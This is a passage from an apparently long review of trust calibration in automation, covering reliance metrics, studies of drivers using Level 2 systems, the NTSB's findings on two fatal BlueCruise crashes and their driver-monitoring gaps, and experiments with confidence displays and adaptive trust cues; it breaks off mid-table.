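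Calibration is difficult to calculate because trust and capability are rarely measured in the same unit. Ebinger and colleagues could show that trust moved in the right direction but not that it reached the right level, because a rating of 5.72 out of 7 can't be compared directly with a success rate. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game that would put both on comparable scales. Players sort pieces with a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of them in time. They choose what share of the work to give it and regularly report their trust. The paper presents a design but no results.

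### Counting the errors

A more practical approach is to measure misuse as the share of the system's wrong actions that a person accepts, and disuse as the share of its right actions that the person rejects.

Suppose a system takes the right action in 80 of 100 cases. User A accepts 76 of the 80 right actions and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. User B accepts 80 actions at random, on average 64 right and 16 wrong. The last column shows a user who accepts every action.

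| | User A | User B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions accepted | 91 | 80 | 100 |
| Wrong actions accepted | 15 of 20 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Right actions rejected | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| Total errors | 19 | 32 | 20 |

User B accepts 80% of the actions of a system that is right 80% of the time, but accepts right and wrong actions at the same rate and so cannot tell them apart. User A can, though not well, and wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects fewer actions than B. A researcher who compared only each user's acceptance rate with the system's accuracy would still call B perfectly calibrated and A too reliant. B would make fewer errors by accepting everything, while A makes only one error fewer than a user who did that.

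Real people sometimes behave like User B and rely on a system as often as it is right, which psychologists call "probability matching". Patton reports that people more often underestimate a system's reliability and rely on it less often than it is right. She also cites experiments in which people working with an automated aid were less accurate than the aid alone, because they rejected good advice.

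Total errors are a fair score only if both kinds of error do equal harm. Suppose rejecting a right action, such as by a needless takeover, does one unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does ten. User A's errors then do 154 units of harm and User B's do 176. Rejecting every action would do only 80, compared with 200 for accepting every action, so under these weights both users would do better to leave the system off, assuming they can do the task well themselves.

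Measuring calibration also requires knowing which of the system's actions were wrong. Experimenters know because they program the failures, and they include many of them. Ebinger and colleagues, for example, put two large swerves into a 15-minute drive. On real roads, wrong actions are much rarer and may go unnoticed unless they cause a crash. Laboratory error rates therefore describe people who see failures far more often than most drivers do.

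### How closely trust and reliance agree

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, their term for what Lee and See call reliance. The correlation across people was low, which suggests that a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. They also reviewed experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence.

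Patton's dissertation covers the same question in more detail. The average correlation between trust and reliance is 0.15, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in reliance. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from a sample of six people, in a paper that also reported −0.16 from six people. The average combines different behaviours, including obeying alarms, accepting the absence of an alarm, and switching on an automatic controller.

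Trust can affect how much each person relies on a system even when the correlation between trust and reliance across people is low. For example, two drivers might use lane centring equally often, although one rates her trust at 6 and the other at 4. In heavy rain, both trust it less and take over more. Comparing the two drivers would show no link between trust and reliance, but following either of them from sunshine into rain would show a clear one. This may be why Ebinger and colleagues, who compared the same drivers under different conditions, found that trust and reliance changed together.

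Changes in reliability can affect people's reliance on automation without changing their trust ratings. In Holland and colleagues' colour task, the automation's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials for one group of 40 people and fell from 100% to 50% for another. Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. Reliance rose in the first group and fell in the second, but only by about two or three percentage points for each ten-point change in reliability. The researchers suspected that people lacked feedback on how well they were doing. A later experiment, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave people immediate feedback, but their trust still did not follow the automation's reliability.

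These results limit what surveys of trust can show about use. Younger people may report more trust in care robots than older people do without being more likely to use them. A car redesign that raises trust ratings by ten points will not necessarily raise use by as much, and opinion polls on driverless cars are a poor guide to who will ride in one. Schaefer's meta-analysis found that a machine's characteristics had a sizeable effect on trust, but their effect on reliance may be smaller.

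Surveys are still informative about trust itself, which has consequences even when it does not change how much people use a machine. Patton argues that an operator who has to depend on a system she distrusts may feel more stress and keep checking it, and then neglect her other tasks.

### Whether calibration studies measure trust at all

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way. In a typical study, the experimenter makes an AI system more or less trustworthy and records how often people follow it, which measures reliance even if the study calls it trust.

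Researchers have defined trust calibration inconsistently for at least thirty years. According to Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Bauhs and Cooke defined it in 1994 as the relation between a user's reliance and a system's reliability. In the same year, Lee and Moray defined it as the relation between trust and capability. The difference matters because, in Bauhs and Cooke's study, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

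The objection applies to the example of Users A and B, whose error rates measure appropriate reliance, not trust. User A may have accepted 15 wrong actions because she trusted the system too much or because she was too busy to check. Better information might help in the first case, but in the second she needs a lighter workload.

Benk and Sokol also argue that calibration only makes sense for well-defined problems, where the options and outcomes are known and someone can say which answer was correct. In their example, a hiker follows an AI system's correct advice about which path is shorter, gets caught in a storm with no shelter, and is injured. The advice was trustworthy, but following it may not have been a good decision. Lane keeping mostly meets the conditions for a well-defined problem, but a care robot's decision about whether to call a man's daughter when he wants to be left alone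 does not. Reasonable people may disagree about the right action, and if they do, researchers cannot count the robot's mistakes. Benk and Sokol criticize researchers for applying calibration to problems it does not suit, but they do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

Lee and See argue that trust takes the place of supervision when people cannot observe a machine directly, and that it guides reliance when the machine is too complex to understand fully. A family member cannot watch a care robot all day, and a passenger cannot inspect a robotaxi's software before getting in, so both have to act on their attitude toward the machine. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* cites some support from research on autonomous combat systems, where the link between trust and reliance grew stronger as the systems became more complex and the situations less familiar.

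This is a good reason to study trust, but it does not justify inferring trust from reliance. The daughter may keep the robot because she trusts it or because nobody else can look after her father, so a researcher has to ask her why she keeps it.

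## Why people stop watching automation that rarely fails

Automation fails far less often on real roads than in driving simulators. A driver whose car steers itself along the same freeway every evening may go years without a serious failure, but partial driving automation (Level 2) depends on her watching the road the whole time as if one were seconds away.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator the parts they can't automate, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display where very little happens.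 Manual skill also fades without practice, so operators of the most reliable machines are the least prepared to take over, which they usually have to do when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal.

Level 2 automation takes over steering and speed, which most drivers manage well, and leaves them to keep watch. Steering by hand forces drivers to look at the road, because the car starts to drift if they don't. When the car holds its own lane, they can look at their phones without any immediate consequence.

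Researchers call it "complacency" when people check an automated system less than they should. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engine gauges. They missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, so competing tasks were part of the cause.

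Neville Moray, whose work with Muir and Lee appears above, objected that calling operators "complacent" presumes a fault that researchers rarely prove. Someone who seldom checks a reliable gauge may be dividing their attention sensibly, and will still miss a failure now and then. This is a good objection for a control room with fifty gauges, but it is weaker on a freeway, where a safe drive can become a crash in a few seconds and the driver has nowhere more important to look than the road.

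A driver who has looked away also needs time to recover situation awareness, Mica Endsley's term for perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Tail lights ahead are easy to see, but it takes longer to realise that they are not moving. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that measured this delay in people driving manually. After looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. After looks of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds, and none of them crashed. At 75 miles an hour, a car travels 55 feet in the extra half second.

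Expectations also affect whether people notice a hazard and act on it. In another experiment that the NTSB cites, people watched brief clips of road scenes. Only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and people missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. Some drivers see the hazard but don't act because they expect the car to deal with it.

### What 200 quiet trips can teach

Suppose one driving system has a critical failure once in every 1,000 trips and another once in every 10,000. If trips are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 200 trips is about 82% for the worse system (0.999²⁰⁰) and about 98% for the better one (0.9999²⁰⁰). Most drivers of either car would have the same failure-free experience.

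| | One failure in 1,000 trips | One failure in 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failure in 200 trips | 82% | 98% |
| Failure-free trips needed to rule out a rate this high with 95% confidence | About 3,000 | About 30,000 |
| Drivers out of a million who see a failure within 200 trips | About 181,000 | About 20,000 |

A driver who starts out thinking her car is equally likely to be either system should, after 200 trips without a failure, put the chance that she has the better one at only 54%. Her trust may rise much more than that. In Guo and Yang's model, with the starting values from the earlier example, 200 successes would raise predicted trust from 0.50 to 0.99, whichever system she had. Someone who drives to and from work each day makes 200 trips in about five months. At that rate, she would need about six years to rule out the worse failure rate and more than sixty to rule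 out the better one.

Even the most careful driver cannot use personal experience to tell the systems apart, but a regulator with records from all million drivers could do so easily, because one system would produce about nine times as many drivers who had seen a failure.

Drivers who judge a car's automation by their own trips tend to overestimate its reliability, because failures cluster in particular conditions. Two hundred dry commutes in daylight give a driver almost no evidence of how the car will respond to a stationary vehicle at night.

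Drivers learn even less about the danger of looking away. Suppose the driver of the worse car has her eyes off the road 30% of the time, and failures are equally likely whether or not she is looking. A failure would happen while she is looking away on only 3 trips in 10,000, so she has a 94% chance of making 200 trips without this happening. Each time she looks at her phone without harm, the habit seems to be safe.

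### A month in a borrowed car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, has worked with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to record how drivers behave as they get used to partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two of their field studies.

In one study, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. The study ran for three years, during which the cars received two software updates, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version. On the highway, all three groups ate, groomed themselves and handled electronics more with Pilot Assist on than off. Drivers in the first two groups grew more distracted in the second half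 of the month. The third group was distracted for more than 30% of its time with the system throughout the month.

The third group had newer software, but the researchers had also recruited it from frequent highway drivers, so they could not tell which difference mattered. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that spending so much time on the roads where the system works best may have sped up the change. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they save both Pilot Assist and eating for easy stretches of road, some of the extra distraction would have happened without the system. This does not account well for the increase over the month in the first two groups.

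An earlier analysis of ten Volvo drivers found a larger change. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). These large ratios are imprecise because they come from only ten people.

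The other study in the 2024 report followed 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and had never used partial automation before. At that time, Autopilot monitored attention only with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a short while, the car displayed a reminder, then gave louder and more urgent alerts, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles.

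Only 72 of those warnings escalated. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could wait and how little they had to do, so the drop in escalations doesn't show that they had become more attentive. They looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder, and they let go of the wheel again sooner once the reminder stopped.

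They probably learned this partly because of the sensor. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. Those drivers could stop the warning by nudging the wheel, whether or not they were watching the road. IIHS president David Harkey also concluded that people trained to treat a nudge as attention will nudge the wheel. But the averages leave out large differences between drivers. One person was responsible for twelve of the sixteen escalations that ended in a lockout.

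Misunderstanding the system adds to the problem. In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more non-driving activities.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, has a hands-free mode that works only on mapped highways Ford has approved. In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this mode hit stationary vehicles eight days apart. The table and account below draw on the NTSB investigation.

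| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
| Braking or evasive steering by driver or car | None | None |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | On the road for 1 second in total | On the windshield throughout |
| Last warning to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
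| Alcohol and drugs (Ford driver) | Police saw no signs of intoxication | Estimated blood alcohol 0.14–0.19 g/dL; cannabis detected |
| People killed | 1 | 2 |

The driver in the San Antonio crash was on his way home to Houston, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane of a straight, lit stretch of Interstate 10. He had a clear view of it for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed, and a driver ahead of him had changed lanes to avoid it. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told police. Investigators could not determine why the Honda had stopped. Its driver, who died, probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 g/dL, nearly four times the legal limit for driving in Texas.

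In Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Another car swerved around the two stopped cars just before a Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car, both died. The Ford's 23-year-old driver was traveling at 71 miles an hour and had a clear view of the Elantra for at most about 5 seconds. At the speed limit, she would have had nearly 8 seconds.

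Neither car braked, largely because of how Ford designed them. Above 65 miles an hour, their adaptive cruise control did not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford wanted to avoid sudden, needless braking in fast traffic, since radar can mistake a bridge or a sign for a stopped car. The separate emergency braking system had no such cut-off, but it required the highest of six levels of confidence that an obstacle was real. The Philadelphia car detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest level. Ford told investigators that it would not expect emergency braking of that generation to respond to a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark.

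The owner's manual warned of some limits, including poor detection of unlit vehicles at night, but it did not mention that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at speeds above 65. A driver who had read the whole manual could therefore still trust the car to stop for a stationary vehicle at those speeds.

The NTSB named overreliance on automation in the probable cause of both crashes, but its evidence is indirect. Its investigators interviewed neither Ford driver and inferred the overreliance from what the drivers did. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road". People also stare at navigation screens in cars with no automation, though without lane centring they have to look up more often to stay in their lane. Automation's role in the Philadelphia crash is even harder to isolate, because the driver was probably drunk and holding a phone,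 and was driving 27 miles an hour over the limit. Cannabis may have impaired her further, but the amount in her blood could not show whether it did, because frequent users can have the same level long after the effects have worn off.

### Why the monitoring missed both drivers

A driver monitoring system is supposed to detect inattention before it becomes dangerous. Older systems infer attention from the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, which is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. Newer ones use a camera and infrared light to track the head and eyes. Both Fords had a camera on top of the steering column. Software sorted the driver's gaze into zones such as the central screen, the instrument panel and the side windows, and counted the driver as attentive only when looking at the windshield.

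A timer started when the driver's gaze left the windshield. After 5 seconds the car gave a warning, with a chime unless the driver was looking at the instrument panel, where a message appeared and the chime followed 3 seconds later. If the driver still did not look up, the warnings grew more urgent and the car eventually braked. But a single look at the windshield of at least 0.2 seconds set the timer back to zero. The San Antonio car recorded this sequence:

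| Seconds before impact | Direction of gaze | Timer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | At least 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 second |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 |

The driver looked at the screen for 4 of the last 5 seconds, and the system classified him as attentive throughout. Under the same rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds in every 5 and never receive a warning.

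The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It adds these 4 seconds to the 5 or 8 seconds he must have looked away before each of two earlier warnings. This slightly overstates the total, because the first warning came 29 seconds before impact and most of the look that triggered it fell outside the 30 seconds. Without that part, the total is still at least 10 seconds.

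The Philadelphia driver defeated the system in a different way. The camera's photograph from 2 seconds before impact shows her upright with her eyes open, holding a dark, straight-edged object in her left hand near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had a volunteer sit in the same posture in the same model of car and look at a phone held in that position. The system recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sat below the phone and pointed at his face, so it could estimate the direction of his eyes but could not detect what was between him and the road. The phone was in almost the same direction as the road. When he looked at the dashboard just below the windshield, the system correctly recorded that he was looking away.

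The Fords' cameras also could not detect drunkenness or drowsiness. Ford had a separate feature that checked the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it worked only when the driver was steering.

### Tests, recommendations and Ford's reply

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, requires eye tracking for its top ratings. According to the NTSB, a system that met the programme's 2025 protocol would have detected more than Ford's did.

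| | The 2022 Fords | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Longest look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds (for repeated short looks) |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

It is unclear whether these rules would have saved the man in the Honda. The San Antonio driver's last looks at the screen were all shorter than 3 seconds. The 10-second total might have triggered another warning, but watching the road for two full seconds after the earlier looks would have reset the count, and the published data do not show whether he did.

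IIHS began rating Level 2 safeguards in 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's head and eyes and whether it reacts when the driver holds a rectangular object in place of a phone. They also try to fool the steering-wheel sensor, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel. Both IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, so a good comparative rating did not mean a system could catch the behaviour in these crashes.

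The NTSB can only recommend changes, and in March 2026 it made six new recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, tells whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it, and warns early enough to keep the driver's eyes on the road. It also wants Level 2 cars to record how their automation was working and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for Level 2 design, including maximum speeds. It asked Ford to improve its monitoring in the same ways, to stop drivers from switching off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on, and to tighten a speed-limiting feature that allows up to 20 miles an hour over the limit.

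In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to jointly develop performance standards for driver monitoring. NHTSA is still doing research. SAE International never responded, so the NTSB closed its request to them. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The company promised to seriously consider the recommendations. Its statement does not contradict the NTSB's criticism, which was mostly about what Ford had designed the system to do, such as resetting a timer after 0.2 seconds.

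Better emergency braking would help even when nobody is watching. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 miles an hour, day or night, and to start braking at speeds up to 90. The NTSB estimates that in a crash at 74 miles an hour, braking from the distance needed to stop from 62 would have cut the impact speed to about 39 and the chance of serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%.

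Bainbridge's irony applies here too, because a car that fails less often gives its driver less reason to watch. The NTSB cites research in which newer systems that steered for longer without interruption led to considerably more distraction than older ones from the same manufacturer. The NTSB therefore favours designs that keep the driver involved. With shared steering, for example, the driver can adjust the car's position in the lane, and the car holds the lane less exactly so that she notices its imperfections. Better displays and training might also help.

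### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Drivers who watch the road less might still be safer overall if the car prevented enough crashes to make up for it. There is good evidence that collision warnings and emergency braking reduce crashes, but cars can have both without Level 2 automation. The useful comparison is therefore between cars that have only these features and cars that also steer themselves.

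IIHS compared the crash rates of Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 with and without Level 2 systems. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, it found no lower crash rate in cars with Level 2, as the NTSB reports, and concluded that Level 2 is a convenience feature. The study does not show that Level 2 causes crashes. If owners seldom switched the systems on, an effect in either direction could be hard to detect. Newer systems may also perform differently.

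Crash counts cannot fill the gap. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla's cars do more Level 2 driving than some competitors' cars, but Tesla also finds out about more crashes because its cars send it crash data, the source of 83% of its reports. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. The reports also omit the miles driven with each system on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

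### The investigations of Tesla

NHTSA has several open investigations of Tesla's driver assistance. According to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*, in March 2026 it escalated one that covers 3.2 million cars, over concern that Full Self-Driving may fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. This could lead to a recall. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame* (Condon, 2026) describes another investigation, opened in 2025, into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology. By July 2026 the agency had also opened 46 special investigations of individual crashes over a decade, more than a dozen of them fatal. Tesla has renamed the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after regulators and car experts complained that the old name misled people about a Level 2 product.

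One of the 46 shows why knowing that a system was on is not enough. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, failed to turn where a residential street ended, crossed a lawn and crashed through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman in her front room. The driver told police that he was using the self-driving software. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that he had engaged it, but data from the car show that he then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles an hour in a 30 mph zone.

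Tesla's head of AI had already given the same account on social media, adding that the driver kept the pedal down even after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The driver was not drunk, according to the police report. The evidence so far suggests that the crash was not caused by a software failure or by the kind of inattention seen in the BlueCruise crashes. Investigators have not yet explained why the driver pressed the pedal, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

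Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, has since reported that a Tesla with driver assistance on crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. A month later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal filings. Parts of these records are redacted, so the public can't easily tell a crash like the one in Katy from one in which the car failed and nobody was watching.

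## Displays, explanations and training that aim to correct trust

A driver who makes two hundred uneventful trips learns almost nothing from them about when her car will fail, so researchers have looked for ways to tell her. While she is driving, the car can display a confidence level or explain what it is about to do. Manuals, training, product names and advertising shape her trust before she first switches the system on. Some experiments on these remedies record only what people say about their trust and others record what people do, and a remedy can change one without changing the other.

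### Live confidence displays

The method goes back to an aviation experiment in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots who saw this information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working.

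A pilot can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which advice to doubt. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in half of all situations and 65% of the time in the other half. A pilot who knows only the 80% average has no reason to trust one piece of advice more than another. A live display separates the two kinds of situation, so her trust can change with the aid's reliability from moment to moment. Lee and See call this temporal specificity.

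A display of the car's confidence can also be wrong, so drivers have to judge the display as well as the car. Lee and Pitts (2026), in *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, tested 20 people in a driving simulator where the car's displayed confidence did not always match its reliability. Drivers made more correct decisions about taking over, and trusted the car more, when the two matched.

In an earlier experiment, *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (2017), drivers received a notice when the automation's confidence fell. Fewer drivers responded late when the notices perfectly matched the need to take over. When the match was poor and drivers could not see why the car was about to drift out of its lane, they were least likely to take over before the drift began. They rated the notices useful and acceptable in every condition, even though their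 behaviour differed.

False warnings can also do lasting damage to trust. In *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, drivers who had experienced several errors stayed sceptical of the car's alerts. Later accurate warnings raised their trust slightly, but not to its original level.

On real roads, failures are so rare that even a good warning system would mostly give false warnings. In the earlier example, one car fails critically once in 1,000 trips and the other once in 10,000. Suppose each warns its driver before 90% of failures, but also on 1% of the trips that would have gone well.

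| Per 100,000 trips | One failure in 1,000 trips | One failure in 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Failures with a warning | 90 | 9 |
| Needless warnings | 999 | About 1,000 |
| Share of warnings that precede a failure | 8% | 0.9% |

A commuter in either car would get about five needless warnings a year, which is hardly a nuisance. But there would be eleven needless warnings for every useful one in the worse car, and more than a hundred in the better car. Drivers therefore have more reason to ignore warnings in a more reliable car, unless the warnings improve too.

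People may also reject advice indiscriminately when a system displays low confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in the journal *Cognitive Research*, found that when an automated decision aid displayed low confidence, people rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and the confidence information had no net effect on their performance. When the aid's reasoning was made more transparent, people used it more accurately, reached correct decisions faster and reported more trust.

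### When the machine's confidence is wrong

A confidence display is only as reliable as the estimate it shows. An image classifier gives each possible label a probability, and designers often use the highest one as its confidence. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, found that these probabilities overlapped heavily for correct and incorrect labels. They trained a second neural network to predict whether the classifier's label was correct, and its scores separated correct labels from incorrect ones much more clearly.

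They then ran two rounds of an experiment, with eight people in each, recruited at the company where the researchers worked. Participants labelled images with two classifiers that were both 80% accurate. Both classifiers asked for help when unsure, but only one used the trained self-assessment. Participants trusted that classifier about 40% more, while team performance was only 5% better. Some extra trust was reasonable, since a classifier that asks for help at the right moments is more useful than an equally accurate one that doesn't. Both figures are imprecise because so few people took part.

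The rule for requesting help also changed with the participant's behaviour in the first round. A classifier started by asking for help whenever its confidence was below 50%. The threshold fell by five percentage points each time the person ignored a request and rose by five each time the person stepped in unasked. This suits people who ignore needless requests, but a driver who ignored several requests because she was reading her phone would also get fewer.

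In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI model's confidence is low for only some of its mistakes. They asked 272 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year, and most had help from a model that was 80% accurate. Some saw the model's confidence in each prediction. Others saw how accurate it had been for similar individuals, which the researchers worked out by training a decision tree on its mistakes. The researchers chose the cases so that the model's confidence was low for half of its errors and high for the other half.

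Both kinds of information helped people judge when to follow the model, and the model's record with similar individuals helped slightly more. The decision tree distinguished the model's right predictions from its wrong ones with only 66% accuracy, so even a weak estimate of a model's reliability can be useful. But in the misleading cases, the display gave people a reason to accept a wrong answer.

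### Explaining what the car detects and intends

An explanation can cover what a car has detected, what it will do next, or why. *Trust calibration through perceptual and predictive information of the external context* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that drivers' trust followed the risk of the situation only when a panel showed both what was around the car and what was likely to happen. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, 2026) tested two kinds of cue separately on a head-up display, with 48 people in a simulator. Cues about what the system had detected improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, while cues about its planned manoeuvre improved the calibration of their trust more. This makes sense because an outline around a pedestrian shows that the car has detected her but not that it will stop.

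Explanations can also change how drivers use the automation. In *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), a study of complex urban driving, drivers switched the automation off less often when the car shared its awareness of the situation, and they were no slower to take over. That reduces disuse if the drivers had been switching it off needlessly, but it could be a loss if some of their interventions had prevented errors.

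Explanations sometimes affect behaviour without affecting stated trust. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023) compared voice or robot-like assistants whose information was accurate either 100% or 67% of the time. Drivers' trust ratings did not change. Drivers complied less often with takeover requests from the less accurate assistant when the assistants explained themselves only on request, but complied equally with both when the assistants volunteered what was happening and why. The unprompted explanations may have made the unreliable assistant as convincing as the reliable one. Obeying a takeover request is often safer than ignoring it, but compliance under unprompted explanations showed poor resolution because it did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

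Reading an explanation takes attention away from the road. In a simulator study of 39 people in Manhua Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their responses to hazards. What drivers prefer is therefore a poor guide to how much a car should explain.

Pedestrians have even less time to interpret a message. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), people trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it displayed high confidence. In interviews, 12 participants said they would trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. One of the 12 considered communicating uncertainty honest. Another participant found the words "Pedestrian Detected" reassuring, but said that percentages such as 20% "make me question the vehicle's actions". A pedestrian who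 sees a low percentage can't tell from it whether the car may have missed her or may fail to stop.

### Cues only when trust seems wrong

A constant display uses attention even when a person's trust is right. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed giving a cue only when someone's choices suggest that their trust is wrong. Their method compares P_A, the machine's chance of doing a task correctly, with P_H, the person's chance of doing it correctly by hand:

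1. Before each task, estimate P_A and P_H. The better choice is whichever is higher.
2. Observe whether the person uses the machine or does the task by hand.
3. Count using the machine when P_H is higher as a sign of overtrust, and working by hand when P_A is higher as a sign of undertrust.
4. Give a cue if the person has just made the worse choice and also made the same kind of error in at least one of the previous two tasks.

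The method never asks anyone about trust. It infers trust from reliance, with the risks described earlier.

*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, Okamura's (2020) doctoral dissertation, describes the main test in detail. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and chose at each checkpoint whether to let it look for potholes or to inspect the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% of the time once a thunderstorm began. The instructions gave the average accuracy of manual inspection as 75%. An on-screen indicator showed all participants the current reliability of the automatic inspection throughout. Of the 194 participants, 116 inspected enough checkpoints to be included in the analysis.

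Four groups received different cues when they overtrusted the drone, and another group received none. The written cue read "This choice might not be a good idea."

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
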